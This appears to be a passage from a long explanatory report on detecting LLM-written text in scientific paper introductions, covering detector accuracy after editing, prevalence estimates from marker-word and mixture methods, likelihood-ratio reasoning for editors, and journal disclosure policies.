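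Hazra and colleagues found that the number of characters a participant changed strongly predicted whether Pangram still flagged the abstract. They also write that people edited more when they knew the source, but in their data those who knew changed 210 characters on average and those who didn't changed 245. This difference could be due to chance.

A change of 245 characters is about 40 words. The amounts varied so much (the standard deviation was 307) that many participants must have changed very little and a few a great deal. Participants who didn't know the source changed GPT-4o's abstracts less than the published ones, where changes averaged 310 characters, and they rated GPT-4o's as more readable. People seem to revise a fluent draft less, which leaves more of the LLM's wording for a detector to find.

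Authors would probably edit drafts about their own research more heavily than people paid to improve a stranger's abstract. The participants with doctorates, unlike the others, edited GPT-4o's abstracts more heavily than the published ones. The detection rate for drafts revised by experienced researchers may therefore be lower than four in five. It could also be lower for introductions, which give an author more to correct, such as a misdescribed study or a research gap that doesn't exist.

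Heavy editing doesn't necessarily hide an LLM's draft. For *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) paid five annotators to revise 250 LLM-written texts by hand, changing more than half of each. The annotators replaced words with synonyms, altered the syntax and reordered sentences, in equal proportions. The texts came from a collection of essays, news, creative writing and introductions to arXiv papers. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that refines simple token statistics, still identified the edited texts with high accuracy.

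This result is surprising if only the share of replaced words matters. One possible reason is that the annotators had to keep the meaning and followed a fixed recipe, so they may have left much of the LLM's phrasing around the words they swapped. An author who deletes a paragraph and writes a new one from memory makes a different kind of change. The annotators were also native Chinese speakers revising English, and may edit differently from other people.

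Tang and colleagues tested detectors on LLM drafts that people had rewritten. With the threshold set to flag 5% of unedited human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of these drafts and the team's own detector caught 69%. The drafts came from LLMs from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, which used newer LLMs and a stricter threshold, Fast-DetectGPT missed more than two-thirds of the unedited LLM abstracts, so a reader can't count on catching 80% of revised drafts today.

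Bao, Rong and colleagues also tried to detect LLM text by more than its wording. They had a small LLM rewrite each text as a simplified version that keeps the ideas but loses most of the style, and ran the detector on that version as well as the original. They added a third version that keeps the style but changes the subject. On the arXiv introductions, which included unedited, hand-edited and software-reworded LLM texts, Fast-DetectGPT alone would rank an LLM text above a human one 76% of the time. Using all three versions raised this to 93%. Across the whole collection, most of the gain came from the simplified version, so LLM-written introductions seem to differ from human ones in content as well as wording. The outline detector of Rajendhran and colleagues relies on the same idea. Whether the order of moves also survives an author's revision is still untested.

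### A human text edited by a professional

Professional editing changes the wording but involves no LLM, so a detector is wrong whenever it flags a paper that only people have worked on. The detectors Park and colleagues tested made this mistake at very different rates on manuscripts by non-native speakers. Park and colleagues also had the versions returned by the editing company, Wordvice, where native speakers correct and rephrase the text according to a 25-page guide. Wordvice allows its editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but forbids AI rewriting.

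The study covers 135,389 pairs of documents from 2018 to 2025, 104,752 of them from before 2023. The typical edit was modest, with added and deleted characters totaling 17.5% of the original length at the median. The average word grew by 0.06 letters, and the average sentence lost about one word. The table shows how often six of the 13 detectors flagged the documents from before 2023.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
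|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After the same edits, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ rated the text as more likely to be machine-written, and MAGE rated it as less likely. Another table in the paper gives changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes (a rise of 5.4 points for Fast-DetectGPT and a fall of 13.0 for MAGE). The effect also grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

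Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable by replacing unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, so detectors based on predictability may flag it as LLM-written. They suggest that a trained classifier such as MAGE instead relies on patterns learned from examples of LLM text, which careful human English may resemble less. This explanation is plausible but doesn't cover every case, since RoBERTa is also a trained classifier and its flags rose slightly. The researchers call their results correlational.

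The direction of the changes is more reliable than the absolute rates. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.5 or above, which is a poor threshold for some detectors. Only 53% of the documents came from Wordvice's academic editing service, and 38% were for university admissions. One of the researchers works for Wordvice. They tested no commercial detectors, so the results don't show how Pangram or GPTZero would score an edited manuscript.

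The study also can't show whether detectors treat second-language writers worse than native speakers, because it includes no native speakers. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a difference, including on essays for the TOEFL English test. Those comparisons are limited too, since the two groups may also differ in topic and genre.

### What this means for authors who write in a second language

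An author who isn't confident in English can submit the text as it is, pay an editor or ask an LLM to improve it. Submitting it unedited risks a false positive from some free detectors, as the table shows. Paying an editor can raise or lower that risk, and the author can't know which detector a journal uses. The low false positive rates of commercial detectors were measured on published abstracts, so they are weak evidence of how often those detectors would flag a manuscript in its author's own English.

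Asking an LLM to improve the English is the cheapest choice and the most likely to make a good detector flag the text. Pangram flagged none of the old abstracts in their original form and 64% after Gemini improved them. Two authors could therefore start with the same weak draft and end up with equally good English, but the one who could afford a human editor would face much less suspicion. Karr and colleagues make a similar point about students who use AI for translation or clarity, but they didn't test translations or any group of multilingual writers.

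Such a flag is correct in one sense, because an LLM did choose many of the words. But it is unfair for an editor to treat it as evidence that the author didn't do the thinking. Detectors that respond to formal vocabulary may add to the problem. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and their LLM versions, Pangram and GPTZero both gave higher scores to texts with more long words and more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary. But Karr and colleagues analysed the originals and the LLM versions together, so this may only reflect that the LLM versions use such words more.

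Journals could make detection matter less by asking less about language help. Chemaya and Martin surveyed 271 academics, mostly economists, in 2023. Only 22% thought authors should report using ChatGPT to fix grammar, and 52% thought they should report using it to rewrite text. Native English speakers were about 14 percentage points more likely than others to want rewriting reported. Part of this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people thought rewriting was unethical.

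### Mistakes, and questions with no yes-or-no answer

Some wrong results are plain failures of the tool, such as when RADAR flags a manuscript that only its author and a human editor have worked on, or when a detector passes an introduction that an LLM wrote in full.

An introduction that a researcher wrote and an LLM then rephrased has no single correct label, so a detector's error rate on such text depends on which label is chosen. In Karr and colleagues' data, Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that Gemini had improved. That is a false positive rate of 64% if the abstracts count as human text, or a miss rate of 36% if they count as AI text. The two rates always add up to 100%, so no improvement to the detector could make both small.

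Tang and colleagues ran a larger version of this exercise on material that included human texts, LLM texts, human drafts that LLMs had rephrased, and LLM drafts that people or programs had revised to read more like human writing. They sorted the same scores first by who wrote the draft and then by whose style the final wording had. Their detector would rank a text with an LLM draft above one with a human draft 89% of the time, but it would rank LLM wording above human wording only 66% of the time. Five of the seven older detectors were better at distinguishing the wording than the draft. Two detectors can therefore disagree about an edited introduction without either being faulty, because one may respond more to who drafted it and the other more to its final wording.

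A journal has to decide which of these questions it cares about before it can judge whether a score is right. Even then, a detector may not be able to enforce the journal's rule. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines conferences that let reviewers polish their own reviews with an LLM but not generate them. The best detector in its tests, Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70% of the fully generated reviews. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of the human-written reviews and 4.6% of the LLM-polished ones, so among reviewers who followed the rules, those who used the permitted help were about 20 times as likely to be flagged. A complete ban would be no easier to enforce, because many polished reviews would pass as human-written.

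Peer reviews are shorter and less formal than introductions, and that study tested mostly free detectors. But the difficulty comes from the journal's rule as much as from the detectors. If a journal allows authors to polish their introductions with a language model but not to draft them with one, it has to work out who wrote the first version from the final version alone.

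## How many published introductions contain LLM text

Researchers can estimate prevalence, the share of introductions in a collection that contain LLM-drafted or LLM-edited text, even though nobody can reliably tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a particular introduction.

### Why a collection is easier to measure than a paper

Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 introductions in a field contained "crucial" before ChatGPT, and that 140 of every 1,000 do this year. Nobody can tell which of the 140 would have contained the word anyway. But chance would typically move the total by only about eight in either direction, so the rise of 70 is almost certainly real.

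Estimating LLM use from word counts works only if the count expected without LLMs is right. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, a large database covering all fields. Between 2016 and 2022 the share of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9% in a year, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. As a control, Gray counted "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are not expected to overuse, and they stayed close to their earlier trend. Gray concludes that LLMs probably helped write more than 10% of the papers published in 2024.

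Counting the texts that a detector flags is useful only if the detector flags LLM text much more often than human text and the researcher knows both rates. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, ran free detectors on sentences from computer science papers mixed with known amounts of LLM text. One of them, RADAR, attributed 98.8% of the sentences to an LLM when none came from one, and 98.9% when 10% did.

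### The estimate for biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues analysed 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, published between 2017 and 2025, that had separate introduction, methods, results and discussion sections. They used 379 marker words from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier study by two of the same researchers. For each word, they calculated the share of documents containing it each month, fitted a straight line to the shares from 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to 2025. The extended line gives *p*, the share of documents that would contain the word if nobody used an LLM, and *q* is the share that actually contains it.

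Let *β* be the share of documents written with some help from an LLM, and *r* the share of those documents that contain the word. The collection is a mixture of the two kinds of document, so:

*q* = (1 − *β*) × *p* + *β* × *r*

which gives

*β* = (*q* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

Nobody knows *r*, because it depends on which LLM the authors used and what they asked for. But it can't be more than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest value that *β* can have:

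*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts contained "these", and the line predicted 33%. The lower bound is 0.17/0.67, so an LLM helped with at least 25% of the abstracts. The earlier study used the gap, *q* − *p*, as its minimum, which here would be only 17%. That is too low because some authors who used an LLM would have written "these" without it. The true share could be far above 25%. If 60% of LLM-assisted abstracts contain "these", it would be 0.17/0.27, or 63%.

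To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues counted documents containing at least one of a set of words instead of a single word. As the set grows, an LLM-assisted document is more likely to contain a word from the set, so *r* approaches 1 and the lower bound approaches *β*. But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written document also contains one of the words, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers tried 19 cut-offs for how common a word could be, discarded the unstable results and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate.

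The same formula can be rearranged to use the documents without any marker words:

1 − *β* = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

For example, 17% of full papers from 2022 contained none of a set of 251 marker words, compared with 5% of those from 2025. If LLM-assisted papers almost always contain at least one of these words, nearly all the papers without any are human-written. Human-written papers would then make up about 5/17, or 29%, of the 2025 papers, and about 71% would have had some LLM help. The published estimate for this set is 68%, and the difference comes from rounding and the trend line.

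Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with a known *β* and recovered it to within two percentage points. However, their simulated human authors used the same vocabulary before and after LLMs arrived, so the test doesn't show whether the straight line is a good forecast.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
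| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| All four sections together | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

A longer section gives an author more chances to use an LLM, so the last column compares passages of equal length. On that measure, introductions rank below discussions and abstracts but well above methods sections. The estimate for introductions hardly falls when only a 255-word passage is counted, which suggests that an LLM used on an introduction usually affects much of it. The estimate also holds up partly because 255 words are about 43% of a typical introduction, compared with 20% of a typical methods section.

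The estimates by country are for full papers, not introductions. In 2025 they were highest for South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%), and much lower for the United States (39%) and the United Kingdom (28%). A paper's country is that of its first author's institution. The estimate was 37% for papers from countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for papers from all other countries.

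### What if human vocabulary changed too?

All these estimates assume that, without LLMs, authors' vocabulary would have kept following its 2018–2022 trend. They count an author who picked up "crucial" from reading LLM prose as an LLM user, and may miss one who had an LLM polish a paragraph and then deleted the marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast becomes less reliable the further it goes from 2022.

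The assumption matters most where authors already used these words often. In 2022, 91% of British papers contained at least one of the 251 words, rising to 95% in 2025. If the share would have stayed at 91% without LLMs, the formula gives an estimate of about 44%. The published figure is 28%, because the trend line predicted that the words would become a little more common anyway. That assumed rise of a couple of percentage points lowers the estimate by about a third. South Korean papers started at 72%, so a similar rise would change their estimate much less.

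Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used LLMs for writing assistance, close to their own estimate of 77% for full papers that year. The comparison is rough because the survey counted people instead of papers and covered other fields as well as biomedicine.

### The mixture method

Another way to handle the unknown *r* is to measure it on text that an LLM has written for the purpose. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, did this for preprints and for journals in the Nature portfolio. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each human-written paragraph to bullet points and then turn the points back into prose. For every word, they calculated the share of sentences containing it in the human and LLM versions.

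With a single word the estimate is simple. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences and 1.8% of the sentences in a new collection. The LLM's share of the new sentences is then (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 20%. To use the whole vocabulary, the researchers calculate how probable each new sentence *x* is according to the human word rates, *P*(*x*), and according to the LLM's, *Q*(*x*). If *α* is the share of sentences that come from the LLM, the probability of seeing the sentence is:

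(1 − *α*) × *P*(*x*) + *α* × *Q*(*x*)

The estimate is the value of *α* that makes the whole collection most probable. The researchers tested this method by mixing known amounts of LLM text into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. When they applied it to real papers from November 2022, it gave 2–3% instead of zero.

By September 2024, the estimates for introductions were 19.6% in computer science, 18.4% in electrical engineering, 9.4% in the Nature journals and 4.1% in mathematics. The mathematics figure is barely above the method's error.

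These are shares of sentences, so they aren't directly comparable to the shares of introductions that Holzwarth and colleagues report. If 20% of sentences come from an LLM, every introduction may have a few such sentences, or a fifth of introductions may consist entirely of them. The 34% of biomedical introductions with some LLM help in 2024 is consistent with either possibility.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers made their LLM text. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM change abstracts to different degrees, proofreading raised the estimate by about one percentage point, restructuring raised it to around 50%, and full generation to as much as 97%. If authors had an LLM restructure every abstract in a collection, the method would estimate that about half the text was the LLM's. Liang and colleagues found a similar rise over time with two other LLMs, and with a prompt that asked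 for the abstract directly. But Holzwarth and colleagues point out that Geng and Trotta got 35% with their own mixture method for computer science abstracts from early 2024, where Liang and colleagues got 18%.

In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, networks trained only on earlier OpenAI models missed most of the abstracts written by GPT-5, so estimates based on GPT-3.5's word rates may also miss some text from the models authors use now.

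### Introductions and discussions in two million papers

In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest ...*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to 2,059,622 biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. They combined each paper's introduction and discussion, because authors make most of their arguments there, and used word rates that Liang's group had measured on biology preprints.

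The estimated share of LLM sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting values predate ChatGPT, so they mostly reflect the method's error, and the increases of 15.5 and 11.4 points are more informative than the final values. The increase was much smaller in methods and results sections.

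The gap between English-speaking and other countries is narrower than the one Holzwarth and colleagues found, partly because Liu and colleagues counted any country where at least 20% of people speak English as English-speaking. That includes South Korea, which had the highest estimate in Holzwarth and colleagues' study. The contrast is clearer between individual countries. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share rose by 3.5 percentage points in papers from the Netherlands and by 10.2 points in papers from China.

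### Why a detector finds so few

Desaire and colleagues got a far lower estimate by running their classifier on published introductions. They took 500 introductions from each of the same ten MDPI journals, published in or shortly before January 2024, and compared them with the 2022 introductions they had used to measure the classifier's false positive rate. The classifier flagged 58 of the 5,000 earlier introductions and 100 of the 5,000 later ones, an excess of 0.8 percentage points. They then ran a larger check on two of the journals, using the last 3,000 papers each published in 2023 and estimating the false positive rate from papers published early that year. The classifier flagged 2.3% of the late papers and 1.1% of the early ones in the *International Journal of Molecular Sciences*, and 1.6% and 0.4% in *Sensors*, an excess of 1.2 percentage points in both.

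One group estimated that authors had used ChatGPT to write or significantly edit 1 to 3% of the introductions it studied. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 11% for biomedical introductions in 2023 and 34% in 2024.

Some of the difference comes from light edits that the classifier misses. The formula for *β* applies here too, with the share of flagged introductions as *q*, the false positive rate as *p* and the detection rate as *r*. For the *International Journal of Molecular Sciences*:

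| Assumed detection rate | What it represents | Share of introductions with LLM help |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | The LLM wrote a new text | 1.4% |
| 67% | The LLM improved the author's text | 1.8% |
| 30% | The LLM corrected the grammar | 4.2% |
| 12% | The rate needed to match Holzwarth and colleagues | 11% |

Even if every author had asked only for grammar corrections, the share would be 4.2%, well below 11%. The gap is probably wider than the table shows, because LLM use grew throughout 2023 and these papers appeared at the end of the year.

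The reason for the rest is unclear. One plausible explanation is that many authors use an LLM on only a few sentences. Desaire and colleagues tested their classifier on introductions that ChatGPT had processed in full. The classifier averages its scores over all the paragraphs, so it would seldom flag an introduction with one edited paragraph. A single added marker word can affect the other estimate. A 12% detection rate is believable for such partial edits, but nobody has measured it.

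The forecast of human vocabulary may also be too low. Kosch and colleagues found that words in human-computer interaction papers started getting longer before ChatGPT could have affected them. If biomedical style changed in a similar way around 2021, a straight line starting in 2018 would underestimate how common marker words would have become without LLMs, and some of the 11% would be human writing.

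The choice of publisher seems a less likely explanation. Holzwarth and colleagues list a separate estimate of 12% for 2023 and 36% for 2024, based on how often marker words occur in papers from four publishers, including MDPI. This estimate isn't conclusive, because it covers full papers and relies on the same assumption about vocabulary.

Better detectors still flag far fewer papers than the word counts do. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She (2026) ran Pangram on the main text of papers from 13 biomedical journals, excluding the methods sections. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021 and at least one passage in 12.4% of the papers from 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of papers from 2025 had LLM help.

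Both studies found more LLM text in papers from South Korea and China than in papers from the United States (32%, 26% and 7.4% respectively for Pangram), so they are probably detecting the same practice at different thresholds. The 2025 papers also had more passages with intermediate scores, which Richard She interprets as LLM text that authors had revised, though human text edited by an LLM could produce the same scores.

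### Drafted or only edited

None of these figures gives the share of introductions that an LLM drafted. Holzwarth and colleagues count an introduction the same way whether an LLM wrote it from a title, translated it from Korean or polished two sentences. The mixture method gives more weight to heavier use, but it can't distinguish many edited texts from a few drafted ones. Desaire and colleagues say they can't distinguish drafting from editing either, and suspect that most of the use they found was editing.

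Authors rarely disclose that they used an LLM, so disclosure statements don't help estimate how many introductions contain LLM text. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found disclosures of LLM use for writing in two.

Surveys can ask researchers directly whether they have drafted papers with an LLM. In one listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, which covered 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% said they had used an LLM to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. These figures count researchers who had ever done so, and the share of papers first drafted by an LLM could be much smaller. The survey is also more than two years old, and some researchers may not admit to drafting with an LLM.

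In 2025, probably fewer than about 15% of papers in these 13 journals had an introduction that an LLM drafted and the author left mostly unchanged. Pangram flagged a passage in 12.4% of the 5,077 papers from that year. The limit is slightly higher because Pangram can miss such introductions, although it flagged at least eight of ten from each of four recent models. The true share may be far lower, since many of the flagged passages were in other sections. Only six papers appeared to be entirely LLM-written, but an LLM may have drafted the introduction of a paper whose other sections a person wrote. There may also be introductions that an LLM drafted and the author thoroughly rewrote, but no study has counted them.

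## Reaching a verdict on one introduction

An editor who checks an introduction's structure, wording and citations, and perhaps runs a detector, may get conflicting results. How much these results prove depends on what kind of LLM use the editor is trying to identify and how common it already is in similar papers.

### Drafted, edited or unchecked

An editor may want to know whether an LLM drafted the introduction, whether an LLM edited it, or whether the authors failed to check what an LLM produced. Most introductions in biomedicine now involve some LLM help. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share at 63% in December 2025. LLM drafts that authors left mostly unchanged are much rarer, probably under 15% in the 13 journals that Richard She screened with Pangram.

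Unchecked output is easier to establish than LLM use because the editor can see it, whereas the editor has to infer whether an LLM drafted or edited the text. If a reference doesn't exist, for example, the editor can say, without estimating a probability, that nobody looked it up.

The prior is the probability an editor would give, before reading the paper, that an LLM drafted its introduction. The best basis for it is the journal's own recent submissions. The author's country is a worse basis. Estimates of LLM help are about twice as high for South Korea and China as for the United States, but they include language correction, and an editor who used them would be accusing a Korean author on weaker evidence than an American one.

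The editor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a reviewer picked out the introduction because it seemed formulaic, its formulaic structure is already part of the prior.

### From a verdict to a probability

The likelihood ratio measures how far a verdict should move the prior. For a verdict of "LLM" it is:

likelihood ratio = detection rate ÷ false positive rate

It applies to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

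odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The student who learned the CARS model caught 90% of Claude's drafts and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals, so a flag from that student multiplies the odds that an introduction is LLM-drafted by 9. If 1 in 10 introductions is LLM-drafted, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. Among 1,000 such introductions, a reader with the same accuracy would flag 90 of the 100 LLM drafts and 90 of the 900 human texts, so half the flags would be wrong.

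Desaire and colleagues' introduction classifier caught at least 85% of newly written LLM introductions and wrongly flagged about 1% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 85. At a prior of 2%, 1,000 introductions would include 20 LLM drafts. The classifier would flag 17 of them and about ten of the 980 human texts, so a flag would be right about 63% of the time.

| Prior | After the reader's verdict (ratio 9) | After the classifier's verdict (ratio 85) |
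|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 63% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The ratios are less certain than they look in the table. The student's false positive rate comes from six errors in 60 texts, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 20%. With a prior of 10%, the probability that a flagged introduction was drafted by a language model would be 67% at the low end of that range and 33% at the high end.

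Both calculations also assume that every introduction is either an LLM's draft or untouched by one. Suppose that among 1,000 introductions, an LLM drafted 100 and corrected the grammar of 400, and the other 500 are entirely human. The classifier flags about 30% of grammar-corrected introductions, so it would flag 85 drafts, 120 corrected texts and five human ones. An LLM would have been involved in 98% of the flagged introductions but would have drafted only 40% of them. If the LLM had improved the 400 texts more freely, the classifier would flag about two-thirds of them, and only 24% of the flagged introductions would be drafts. An editor who reads "AI" as "an LLM drafted this" would be wrong in most of these cases, even with a very accurate detector.

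### What a "human" verdict is worth

A verdict of "human" has its own likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

Grammar-corrected introductions receive a "human" verdict 70% of the time, compared with 99% for introductions written without an LLM, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.71. If half of a journal's authors have an LLM correct their grammar and the rest use none, a "human" verdict lowers the probability of correction from 50% to 41%. An editor checking whether authors obeyed a rule to disclose all LLM use therefore learns very little from the verdict.

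A "human" verdict is more reassuring about drafting. If the detector catches 85% of LLM-drafted introductions, the likelihood ratio is 0.15, and the verdict lowers a 10% prior probability of LLM drafting to under 2%. But this holds only if the detector can recognise the LLM the author used. Pangram missed about 80% of the abstracts by Muse-Glimmer, and at that rate a "human" verdict would lower a 10% prior only to 8%.

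### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios of several signs together is correct only if the signs are independent within each group. Among human-written texts, for example, those with one sign must be just as likely as the others to have the next.

Two detectors may wrongly flag the same human text, since plain, predictable prose can set off both. Suppose each catches 85% of LLM drafts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and both flag the same introduction. If their results were independent for each kind of text, the combined likelihood ratio would be 7,225, which would raise a 2% prior probability of LLM drafting to 99%. If the second detector instead repeats half of the first one's false positives, both flag 0.5% of human texts. If they also jointly catch 80% of LLM drafts, the ratio is 160 and the probability is 77%. If they always agree, the second adds no evidence and the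 probability is 63%, the same as with one detector.

Signs of structure and style overlap in a similar way, because an author who follows a textbook will show most of them at once.

If an introduction's style raises suspicion, a different kind of evidence adds much more than a second style check. An invented reference is one example, because a textbook style doesn't make an author cite articles that don't exist.

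### Which signs can bear the most weight

The table ranks the signs by how much an editor can safely rely on them. The ratios come from studies of different texts and LLMs, so they are only rough guides.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover chatbot phrases | Not measured, probably very high | Someone pasted in an LLM's output without reading it properly |
| Invented reference | Not measured, probably high | An LLM supplied the citation and nobody looked it up |
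| Confident "AI" label from Pangram | About 100 or more, on published abstracts | An LLM chose much of the wording |
| Structure, judged by a reader who knows the CARS model | About 9, from one student | An LLM planned the argument |
| Real source that doesn't support the sentence | Not measured, probably low | Nobody read the source carefully |
| One word such as "crucial" | About 3, for text edited by GPT-3.5 | Possible LLM editing |
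| Opening claim that the topic is important | 1.3 to 1.8 | Almost nothing |
| General impression of an untrained reader | About 1.3, for the urologists who judged abstracts | Almost nothing |

Invented references rank above a detector score as evidence, although nobody has measured how much more often they appear in model-drafted introductions than in human-written ones. An author can check a disputed reference and answer the charge by sending a copy of the article, but can't show that a score is wrong. An invented reference is also a fault whether a person or a model wrote the paper.

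Leftover phrases are text from a chatbot's replies or interface that an author copied along with the draft. Desaire and colleagues mention "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, and "as an AI language model". TechSpot reports further examples from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, such as "here is a summary" and an offer to make changes. CERN Courier's (2026) account of arXiv's rules includes another example, an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

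Such phrases have an innocent explanation only in papers that quote chatbots, but few papers contain them. By mid-2024, a list kept by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and the website Retraction Watch had about 100 papers in which authors had probably used ChatGPT without disclosing it. An author who reads the text once before submitting will usually delete these phrases, so their absence is very weak evidence that a person wrote the introduction.

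Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references and found that research tools almost never invent citations when they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. The remaining errors are small mistakes in the details of a reference and real papers cited for claims they don't support. People make both kinds of mistake too, so as tools improve, citation errors will become weaker evidence of who wrote the text.

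### What authors have to disclose

Whether an author broke a rule depends on the journal. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, offers a common classification in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) but leaves each publisher to develop its own policy. The table compares three publishers and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow.

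| Organisation | Correcting grammar | Heavier editing | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | No declaration for basic checks | Declare substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation | Inappropriate without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author |
| Springer Nature | Declare AI-assisted copy editing | Declare, and keep human oversight | Undisclosed use for core research reasoning is banned |
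| ICMJE | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Royal Society | Declare | Declare | LLMs may only improve readability and language |

An author who has ChatGPT fix some verbs and doesn't disclose it complies with Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (updated June 2026) but breaks the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*. Elsevier does ask for a declaration when authors use AI to translate text or to select, generate or edit references.

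An earlier version of Springer Nature's policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, told authors that they didn't need to declare AI-assisted copy editing, but the current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells them to declare it. An undeclared LLM edit in an older Springer Nature paper may therefore have been within the rules, so an editor has to apply the policy that was in force when the author submitted.

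The current rules are also less clear than they could be. A table in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI into green (permitted), amber (caution) and red (banned). Polishing the language is green, and the only comment there on disclosure is that it "enhances trust and transparency". Someone who read only that table could reasonably conclude that disclosure is optional.

The ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (*Up-Dated ICMJE Recommendations*, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors who used an LLM should describe in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper how they used it. Journals may treat failure to disclose this use as misconduct "in some circumstances", which the committee doesn't list there.

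arXiv isn't a journal, and its moderators don't conduct peer review. It asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, and it enforces a separate rule against unchecked output.

### Asking the authors

An editor who suspects undisclosed LLM use can ask the authors about it. Hong Zhou and Marie Soulière, who both have roles at the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an organisation that advises journals, recommend that editors "query but don't accuse". In *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), they suggest a neutral message saying that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance and asking the authors to clarify. They advise against rejecting a paper on suspicion alone, but an editor may reject it if the authors can't resolve the concerns.

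For the introduction on subtitled video, with its untraceable reference to Okafor, the message might read:

> Our policy asks authors to state whether they used generative AI to prepare the manuscript. Some features of your introduction are consistent with such use. Could you tell us which tools you used, if any, and for what? We also could not find the article by Okafor and colleagues (2020) and would be grateful for a copy.

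Elsevier tells authors who use AI to keep records, such as prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and to be able to supply documentation if an editor asks. An author who used no LLM has no such records, so their absence can't count against someone who denies using an LLM.

Drafts and version histories are useful evidence for any author's work. A series of files in which the gap statement changes over several weeks is good evidence that a person worked out the argument. Many authors overwrite their files, so a missing history is weak evidence that an LLM did. A history can also mislead, because an author can type out an LLM's text by hand.

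Editors can also ask the author what Brandt's study did and why it doesn't already answer the paper's question. An author who planned the introduction should be able to explain both. A short conversation is more informative than email, because an LLM could write a plausible emailed reply, but an author who isn't fluent in English should be free to bring a co-author. Even if the answers don't settle who wrote the text, they show whether the gap is real.

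Confidentiality rules also limit the use of detectors. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells reviewers and editors not to upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. Springer Nature warns that even some institutional versions of detectors keep uploaded texts and train on them.

### Accusations, suspensions and retractions

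Talbot (2025, *Ethics Clinic*) describes a case, discussed at a meeting of science editors, in which a reviewer uploaded a manuscript to an open AI checker without the journal's permission. The tool estimated that 75–82% of the text was AI-generated. This is easy to misread as the probability that the author used an LLM. Without the tool's false positive rate for papers like this one, the editor couldn't turn the estimate into a probability. The participants spent much of the discussion on whether the reviewer had breached confidentiality.

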